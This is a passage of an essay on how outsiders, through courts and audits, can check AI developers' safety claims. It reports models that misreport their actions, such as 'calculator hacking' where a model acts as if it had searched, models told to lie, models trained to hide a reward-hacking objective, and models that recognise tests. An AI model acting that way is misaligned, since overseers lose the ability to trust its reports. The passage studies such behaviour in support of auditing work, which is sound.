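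The evidence so far concerns judges who know less than the debaters. The usual measurements don't show how accurate judges are when one debater is stronger than the other. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines two of these measurements. The win rate is how often one debater beats another, with the two swapping sides so that neither benefits from an easier answer. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the truth when two identical copies of a debater face each other, so it describes only evenly matched debates. Michael and colleagues also matched their debaters, as did the experiment with two copies of Claude, so these studies offer no figure to compare with the 19 percent from the contest formula.

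*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more convincingly for positions they already hold. This resembles De Mot and Miceli's idea that true evidence is cheaper, and it hints that the truthful side may have a natural advantage. But a model's prior belief can be false, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure with their design whether judges reached the right answer.

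Computer scientists have also tried to design debates in which resources stop mattering. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2023 proposal called doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs computation that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and a dishonest debater gains nothing from having exponentially more. Roughly, the debaters break a long argument into small steps, and the opponent points to a step it says is false. Because the dispute is then about one step, which the judge checks herself, having more computation doesn't help.

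Some safety claims can be broken down into steps that a judge can check. If a developer states that its model refused 9,900 of 10,000 dangerous requests, a challenger can point to the transcripts that the developer scored wrongly, and a judge can read them in an afternoon. The challenger needs access to the transcripts to do this. A claim that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested can't be broken down in this way.

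## Asking a court to order disclosure

A claimant who wants the transcripts behind a developer's safety claim can ask the developer for them and, if it refuses, ask a judge to order their release. In a US federal lawsuit, the complaint has to allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. The claimant then sends written requests, the developer objects, and the lawyers negotiate. If they can't agree, the claimant files a motion to compel, which a magistrate judge usually decides and a district judge can review. The evidence must be relevant, and the burden of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case.

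Cen and colleagues followed requests for court-ordered disclosure through 13 lawsuits and groups of lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. They started with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then traced citations to find more. Their collection can therefore illustrate how requests fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Why access is hard to justify

A developer can object that the evidence would be of little use to the claimant. It may argue that a general description of the system is enough, that its own tests settle the matter, or that a person made the decision and used the software only as an aid. It can also object that disclosure could expose trade secrets or users' conversations, or take too much work.

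Cen and colleagues found that these objections combine into a circle, which they call the "privatization of proof". The claimant can't justify access without information about the system, and the developer doesn't have to provide that information until the claimant justifies access. A family might suspect, for example, that a developer knew its chatbot handled suicidal users badly. The family could best justify access to the developer's internal tests by pointing to one that the chatbot failed, but any such test would be in the developer's files.

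Some claimants get past the first stage with evidence they can collect themselves. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring software case, Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge accepted the speed and pattern of the rejections as grounds to infer automated screening, and let the case proceed.

Mobley's lawyers then asked for the data Workday had used to check its screening tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The lawyers pointed to Workday's own fact sheet, which described statistical tests for bias in the same tool, but the court accepted Workday's answer. The lawyers also wanted records of how real applicants had fared. Workday said those belonged to its customers, and the customers referred the lawyers back to Workday, whose servers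 held the records.

### Seven sources of the gap

Cen and colleagues identify seven things a developer usually has and a claimant usually lacks. The right-hand column below applies their list to a family suing over a chatbot.

| Source of the gap | What it covers | What the family might need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's internal workings, or just the ability to send it prompts | The version their relative used, with the same settings |
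| Data | Training, feedback and benchmark data | The examples that shaped its replies to people in distress |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions | The reasons for releasing a version or changing a safeguard |
| Logs | Records of how people used the system | The full conversations and any internal safety flags |
| Expertise | People who can frame requests and rebut technical claims | An expert who doesn't work for a developer |
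| Computing power | The capacity to run large tests | Thousands of repeated long conversations |
| Infrastructure | Tools for running and analyzing tests | Software that can replay a conversation as it happened |

Disputes over access usually concern models and data, but a claimant who wins access to a model may still lack the expertise, computing power and infrastructure to learn anything from it. In a 2017 case, Houston teachers challenged a secret formula that scored them on their students' test results. Under a protective order, which limits who can see evidence and what they can do with it, their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could. He still couldn't reproduce a single score, because each one depended on data about every other teacher.

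The judge did not order disclosure of the trade secrets but found that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The school district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could check. A regulator could likewise refuse to rely on a safety claim until someone outside the developer can verify it.

Cen and colleagues suggest that good documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests might partly make up for limited access to the model. Experiments can measure how much one kind of access makes up for the loss of another. If one side in a lawsuit refuses to hand over source code or a model's internal workings, the other can still negotiate for other kinds of access.

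### Source code for DNA software

The clearest contrast in the collection comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a particular person's DNA is in a mixed sample. Prosecutors use its results, and defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code to check whether the program correctly carries out its published method.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned a trial judge's order to disclose the code. The court reasoned that patents and articles already described the method, and that a declaration for the defense showed a good understanding of it. That understanding weakened the defense's argument for seeing the code.

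A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, 35 of them conducted by law enforcement agencies or the program's developer, Cybergenetics. The program's creator, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers, and every study predated the version used in the case. The judges found it circular to use the developer's evidence as a reason to deny the access needed to challenge that evidence.

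The defense in *Pickett* also had an example from another DNA program, FST. An audit of FST's code had found that the program left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. Nobody could have learned this from the written method. The auditors had the code only because a federal judge ordered its disclosure in an earlier case.

Cen and colleagues identified 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over source code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them, under several legal standards for scientific evidence. The three exceptions were among the more recent cases, and in each the defense could point to errors that independent review had found in comparable software.

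The 21 refusals were not independent of one another. The *Pickett* judges called the earlier rulings a "house of cards" because courts had relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer. The refusals also all involved a single product, in cases where the software was evidence against someone accused of a crime. The count therefore doesn't measure how often a judge would refuse access to an AI model when the model's own behavior is the subject of the lawsuit.

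An expert can find a mistake in ordinary source code by reading it, but an AI model's behavior comes largely from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in that way. Someone investigating a chatbot would usually learn more by testing the version at issue. What one claimant learns can still help another justify a request for disclosure, but protective orders often prevent claimants from sharing it.

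### When the objections are justified

A competitor could save years of work by learning how a developer trained its model, and a judge can't make an expert forget what she has read. Security is an even stronger objection to releasing the model itself, because anyone with a full copy could remove its safeguards and no one can recall a stolen copy.

Courts usually deal with such risks by restricting access, but the restrictions can make the access useless. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics offered to let the defense inspect the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance. Only handwritten notes were allowed, with no electronic devices or internet. The expert would have faced automatic liability of $1 million and needed $3 million of insurance. The appeals court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible.

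Judges have a harder time assessing a claim that disclosure would take too much work, because the producing party knows its own systems best. In a lawsuit over Michigan's automated detection of unemployment fraud, the state agency proposed to open each record on screen, print it and scan the page. Lawyers for the private contractors that had built the system replied that a single database query could export the same records. The judge couldn't settle the technical question without help from both sides' computer staff, but she ruled that a party can't use its better knowledge of its own data to obstruct reasonable requests.

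In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta over its use of books to train its Llama models and asked for raw data behind one stage of the training. The judge refused because Meta's technical paper described that data as "massive" compared with what it had used. Meta had written the passage to explain why it preferred a small set of good examples, but the court treated it as evidence that the data would be hard to produce.

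Meta's searches were also incomplete. It produced a former employee's download logs only after a company witness testified that it couldn't find such evidence. The authors learned of an important internal database from a hyperlink in another document. In November 2025 the court allowed further discovery, five months after it ruled for Meta on the main copyright question. The judge had decided that question on an incomplete record, though the later evidence might not have changed the ruling because it was mainly about how Meta had obtained the books.

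### The *New York Times* and OpenAI

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other newspapers and authors brought similar suits. These are copyright cases, so they bear on model safety only by analogy. But the newspapers wanted training data and chat logs, which an injured user might also want, and they had much more money to spend on getting this evidence than such a user would.

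OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines in a tightly controlled environment to search its training data for the newspapers' articles, instead of searching the data itself. This left the newspapers to do the technical work on a system that OpenAI understood far better. They had spent more than 150 hours on it when, in November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names or folder structure, and without those the newspapers couldn't reliably trace their articles.

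OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says that a change to the machine, which the *Times* had requested, wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive the newspaper was using incorrectly, and that the searches only needed rerunning. Whoever was at fault, the newspapers would have had to repeat the work. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, 150 hours cost $75,000. Most injured users, unlike a large newspaper, can't afford to spend that twice.

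The newspapers then tried to shift the work to OpenAI by sending it nearly 500 million requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny. OpenAI called this unreasonable, and it had a point, since answering one request per second would have taken almost 16 years. They eventually compromised, with OpenAI agreeing to search its training data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This method can miss paraphrases and short excerpts, as well as copies on other websites that don't contain one of the chosen sequences.

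The parties also fought over logs of ChatGPT's replies. The newspapers learned almost a year into the case that OpenAI hadn't been preserving these logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, even when users had deleted the chats. The parties agreed to end this general duty in September 2025, though OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and new ones linked to the newspapers' web domains.

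OpenAI says the *Times* at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news organizations asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million of the tens of billions it had kept, and the article says the news organizations accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this because the other logs could help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. A claimant who wants to show how often a model fails could similarly argue for access to ordinary conversations.

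OpenAI objected that the people who wrote those messages had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the company argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. Removing names also gives limited protection when people describe their jobs, families and illnesses.

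District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect them. He also noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. Few of them, though, can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read those conversations. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein asked whether Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", rather than deciding the question afresh. This standard makes it hard for a party that loses before a magistrate judge to win on review.

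In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predated OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. A safety claimant may also need logs from before a developer improved its safeguards.

The newspapers asked for sanctions in July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) quotes their lawyers accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its training data and logs. The lawyers relied on testimony from an OpenAI employee, most of which is redacted in the public filing. If they are right, Wang spent much of the case weighing claims of burden that OpenAI knew were false.

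### Chatbot injury suits

Courts have begun to receive similar requests in cases about physical and psychological harm. California has consolidated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in one San Francisco court. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight lawsuits described in the original motion concern deaths. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing.

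Internal test records would bear directly on the allegation about testing, but even an order for full disclosure might produce none. Cen and colleagues describe an Idaho case in which disabled people won access to the formula that set their care budgets, but the state had never tested it for accuracy or bias. If OpenAI never ran a relevant test, that would support the claimants' case.

The legal theory also affects what the claimants can ask for. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", while traditional product liability law covers products. If the judge agreed with OpenAI, requests about defective design would be much less relevant.

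The claimants don't always have the conversations. The estate of Suzanne Adams is suing because her son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. Its lawyers had some publicly available chats, but none in which he discussed killing his mother or himself. They allege that OpenAI refused to provide the full history (Fortune, 2025). According to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI cited a confidentiality agreement. Adams wasn't the user, so her estate needs another person's private messages to prove its case.

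Adam Raine died by suicide at 16. OpenAI argued that a "full reading" of his chat history showed ChatGPT hadn't caused his death and had directed him to help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. These figures come from the complaint, as reported in Orlins's strongly critical *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. The conversations alone can't show what OpenAI knew, so the parents would also need records of how the flags worked, whether anyone saw them and what the company did in response.

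The most detailed ruling so far came on 3 December 2026. In February, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in California. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for violent content but didn't tell the police, and Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has said the messages didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police, which is an imminent and credible risk.

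The claimants had already obtained chat logs and used them in their complaints. OpenAI asked District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep this material out of the public file. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) lists OpenAI's three grounds: a Canadian police investigation, a US law that protects stored electronic communications, and privacy in British Columbia.

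Corley rejected all three. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she wrote that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the stored communications law applied to ChatGPT. She called a request to seal everything "particularly inappropriate" because much of the material had already appeared in the press.

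She did allow narrow redactions. She agreed to the claimants' request to remove practical advice on making explosives and other weapons. She refused their request to remove some sexual content, because a central issue was how ChatGPT had answered a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* gives 8 December as the date for unsealing the documents.

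OpenAI lost largely because it had the burden of proof. A claimant has to justify a request for evidence, but a party that wants to keep court documents secret has to give specific and compelling reasons. Publication will also help people outside the case, because lawyers in the San Francisco suits can use the conversations to justify more precise requests. But the conversations can't show how OpenAI's staff decided in June 2025 not to call the police, so the claimants need internal records or testimony for that.

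### Requests aimed at the weaker party

Courts can also compel evidence from people with far fewer resources than a developer. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the demands overly broad and saw them as intimidation.

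One subpoena went to The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). He later complained that insurers had refused to cover the organization because of news about the subpoena. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that works on AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home during dinner. He said OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*).

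Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to silence critics. In a public response covered by The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that service by a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53.

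Questions about funding can be legitimate. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI showed that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a study without disclosing that they had paid for it, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. Kwon's explanation is therefore a good reason to ask a nonprofit who funds it, but a much weaker reason to ask for every private message about a bill. A large company can send a broad request at little cost, while the recipient has to hire a lawyer even to object.

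Injured people face such demands too. Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, citing a *Financial Times* report, recounts that OpenAI asked the Raine family for guest lists, photographs and eulogies from Adam's memorial services. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". A company that disputes the cause of a death has reason to look for witnesses who knew the person's state of mind. A judge could meet that legitimate need by asking for the names of a few close friends, without making the family hand over the eulogies.

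### A three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test to help judges decide these disputes consistently. The judge first compares the two sides on each of the seven kinds of access. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.

The judge then works out the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim, which serves as a baseline. The requested access passes if

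requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. A request for exactly the baseline always passes, so a claimant with a recognized claim can always get some access.

Finally, the developer can offer a substitute, such as a secure room or a neutral expert. The substitute must be as useful for proving the point and not lower the ratio of benefit to risk. A developer that values secrecy above all could instead let the court draw an unfavorable conclusion from the missing evidence.

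Suppose a family claims that a chatbot worsened a relative's suicidal thoughts. The family has part of the conversation from his phone, and the developer has the rest, along with the model and its test results. The baseline might be the full conversation and the ability to test the same version of the model. The amounts below are invented.

| Request | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
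| Baseline | $200,000 | $40,000 | 5 | Passes |
| Baseline plus internal self-harm tests and safety flags | $600,000 | $100,000 | 6 | Passes |
| All users' conversations about self-harm | $1 million | $500,000 | 2 | Fails |
| A full copy of the model | $300 million | $30 million | 10 | Passes |

The results in the first three rows are sensible, but a request for a full copy of the model passes easily because a replacement would cost so much, even though the family hardly needs one. Cen and colleagues expect such requests to fail, and they rely on the substitution step to correct an inflated benefit. Read literally, that step makes the problem worse, because the developer couldn't offer test access, which has a ratio of 5, in place of a copy with a ratio of 10.

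They measure benefit by replacement cost because nobody can know in advance how much a piece of evidence will improve the chance of winning. But some evidence, such as a lost conversation or an internal memo, has no replacement cost because the family can't buy another copy at any price.

The risks are no easier to measure. A developer has a reason to exaggerate the risk of releasing whatever would hurt it most. In the example, the internal tests fail if the judge puts the risk above $120,000 instead of at $100,000, and only the developer has the information to estimate it. An error would leave the results unchanged if it inflated every risk by the same factor, because all the ratios would fall together. The formula also counts only the developer's own risk, so it leaves out harm to users whose conversations become known, or to the public if a dangerous model leaks, unless the developer would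 pay for that harm.

A judge can still use the test without assigning dollar amounts. She can ask what the family needs to reproduce the failure, what each further item would add, and whether a safer substitute would work as well. She can also look at a small part of the evidence before deciding about the rest. Cen and colleagues cite *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a discrimination case in which a bank objected to the cost of restoring old emails from backup tapes. The court had a sample restored first to see what the tapes were likely to contain, then allowed the rest to be restored and made the claimant pay part of the cost.

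In the chatbot case, a judge could order the developer to let one independent expert read a random sample of 1,000 conversations, with names removed, that the developer's system had flagged for self-harm. If the model had responded badly in a large share of them, the family would have grounds to ask for more.

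## How much access, data and computing power an independent test needs

An expert who reads 1,000 conversations that a developer's system has already flagged will probably find any failure that is common among them. A rare failure in ordinary use takes far more evidence to find. If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials is

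1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 trials have only about a 10 percent chance of finding it. A tester needs about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance.

### What a clean test proves

If a tester runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 percent of such tests. For other test sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

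A 0.3 percent limit on the failure rate still allows many failures in a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a 0.3 percent failure rate would mean 3 million failures.

A regulator might think it equally likely that a model never fails in a certain way or that it does so once in 10,000 uses. After 1,000 trials without a failure, she should lower her belief that the model is faulty from 50 percent to only 47.5 percent. After 30,000, she should lower it to just under 5 percent. A developer can therefore truthfully report a small test with no failures that provides almost no evidence of safety, while a challenger may need a test 30 times larger to show the problem. At an assumed $10 for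 each long run of an AI agent, 30,000 trials would cost $300,000.

Measuring how often a failure happens takes more work than finding one. To estimate the rate to within about 20 percent, a tester needs to see around 100 failures, which takes about a million trials if the model fails once in 10,000 uses.

These figures also depend on the tester drawing trials at random from the uses that matter. Thirty thousand runs of one prompt would reveal little about other prompts.

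### Getting more from each trial

A tester can save trials by concentrating on inputs likely to cause failures. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of runs to find which inputs tend to cause failures, tests more of those, and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. It measured error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 percent with a relative standard error of about 1 percent. To make the same correction for a public chatbot, a tester would need to know how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and the developer has the best data on that.

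Jones and colleagues used small tests to forecast rare failures. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it hadn't given one. They took the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to them on a suitable scale, and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

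Estimating the probability of a particular harmful answer can take much less computing power if the tester can see the probability the model assigns to each word, because a single pass is then enough. Without those numbers, the tester has to run each query many times. The forecasts also assume that test queries resemble the queries people will send after release, which an outsider may be unable to check.

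*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may fail a task only because it used up the computing budget for that trial, so tests with small budgets can miss abilities that appear with larger ones. A reviewer with a fixed grant has to choose between many short runs, which are better for finding rare failures, and fewer long ones, which are better for finding the limits of what the model can do.

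### What a developer's own conversations add

Developers have records of how people use their models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to test how well such records predict a new model's behavior. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave, then compared the forecast with what happened after release.

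Forecasts from recent private conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts still predicted which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time, so an outsider without private data can learn something useful. But WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so it might work less well for another company's models.

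Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. For the kinds of misbehavior that the researchers normally judged using that reasoning, the average error on WildChat was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. When the researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it identified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests. It mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests, and the rate for simulated conversations was similar.

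Some forecasts were unreliable even with private data. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, probably because the test setup differed from the real product. Overall, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as in the previous model. An outsider would need the developer's figures for the previous model to make even that simple forecast.

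Even this much data is too little to reliably detect rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it at least once is again about 10 percent.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving reviewers access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. It distinguishes five levels of access.

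| Access | What the reviewer gets | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Standard test sets and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model without copying it | Automated searches that use the model's internals, study of its inner workings, and further training to bring out hidden abilities |
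| White-box | Full access to the model | The same tests, with the option of copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones might reveal a problem. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Some dangers don't show in a model's ordinary outputs. For example, Casper and colleagues cite research in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely removed a model's safeguards.

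With de facto white-box access, the reviewer sends an analysis to run on the developer's computers and gets the results back. Because the model stays on those computers, this could address one of the developers' strongest objections, the risk that someone will steal the model. The reviewer still has to trust the developer to run the analysis honestly.

Casper and colleagues reviewed what each level of access makes possible, but they did not measure how much each increase in access improves a finding, or whether more data could produce the same improvement.

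### Exchanging one resource for another

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits to measure how much of each resource an audit needs. In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one question about the model under review. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it had to work with, and the probe's size, which was their measure of computing power. Access ranged from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. They ran each combination 64 times.

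They then drew level curves, each joining the combinations of resources that produce an equally good audit. If a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If it runs parallel to an axis, adding more of the resource on that axis doesn't improve the audit.

In the first audit, the probe tested 1,650 small classifiers, simple programs that give yes-or-no answers. It estimated each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. With all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the models' outputs, so the main difficulty is getting enough of them. If the result carries over to real hiring software, a claimant such as Derek Mobley would gain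 more from records of how applicants fared than from the code.

In the second audit, the developer is dishonest. When the auditor asks how the model treats one person, the developer returns the model's answer for a similar person who got the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

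With only yes-or-no outputs, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever person it belongs to. Averaged over all the data and computing budgets, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe had access to the number behind the yes or no, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7.

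How much access helped also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a side experiment, the developer substituted the most similar person with the opposite result. The model was usually unsure about such people, so the score behind its answer was enough to expose nearly every substitution. Goyal and colleagues made their main test harder by choosing substitutes about whom the model was similarly confident.

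### Detecting lies

The third audit tested whether the probe could detect when a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers used Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, which anyone can download. The users' questions asked whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

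The table gives average AUROC scores across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

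Some of these resources can replace each other. A probe given word probabilities and 560 transcripts did about as well as one given only the text and 1,800 transcripts, with a score of 0.85. A probe given six hidden layers and 560 transcripts matched one given a single hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, with a score of 0.98. A developer that refuses to reveal more than one layer could therefore offer extra transcripts.

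On average, though, no amount of data in the study made up for having no hidden layer. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, slightly worse than the 0.92 it scored with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. For Mistral, however, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer beat 100 with one. An auditor negotiating over an unfamiliar model can't know in advance which pattern it will follow.

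A judge applying the three-part test for disclosure could use such results to set the minimum access a claimant needs. This result would support granting access to one hidden layer rather than a full copy of the model, provided that the lies in dispute resemble those in the training data.

Goyal and colleagues also tried the trained probes on three new kinds of lie: denying knowledge of a dangerous subject, choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question, and giving a false self-description. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For wrong answers to dangerous questions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. When probes had access to hidden layers, training them on more transcripts of the familiar kind of lie made them slightly worse on new kinds, on average, probably because they learned details specific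 to models that had been told to lie. A real investigation is more like this harder test, because investigators don't have thousands of labeled examples of a deception they haven't yet discovered.

### How far these results apply

The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on artificial data. The third used real language models, but it covered only one kind of audit, and the models were much less capable than those now in dispute. It is hard to say how much access an auditor would need to detect deception by a leading model that carries out long tasks.

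This study found that computing power added little to lie detection, but it measured computing power only by the size of the probe. The probe never exceeded about 200,000 adjustable numbers per block, while the language models have tens of billions. The measure left out the cost of running the model under review, which is likely to be the larger expense for an outside reviewer.

The level curves also overstate what an auditor could achieve, because they plot the best of the 64 runs for each combination, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. With only the text of Mistral's replies, a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, the best run scored 0.81, while the average was 0.78. The lie-detection scores in the table avoid this problem because they are averages. A better-designed method, however, might get more out of the same resources.

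### Looking for an unknown problem

In all three audits, the auditor knew what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested a more open-ended search by training a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to hide that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model queries. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) found the objective.

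This supports Casper and colleagues' argument only weakly. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered.

Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which can repeat the search many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one investigator tools to chat with the model, analyze data and examine the model's internals. It solved the same game only 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions, so a reviewer with extensive access can still miss the problem.

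AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside its usual assistant role.

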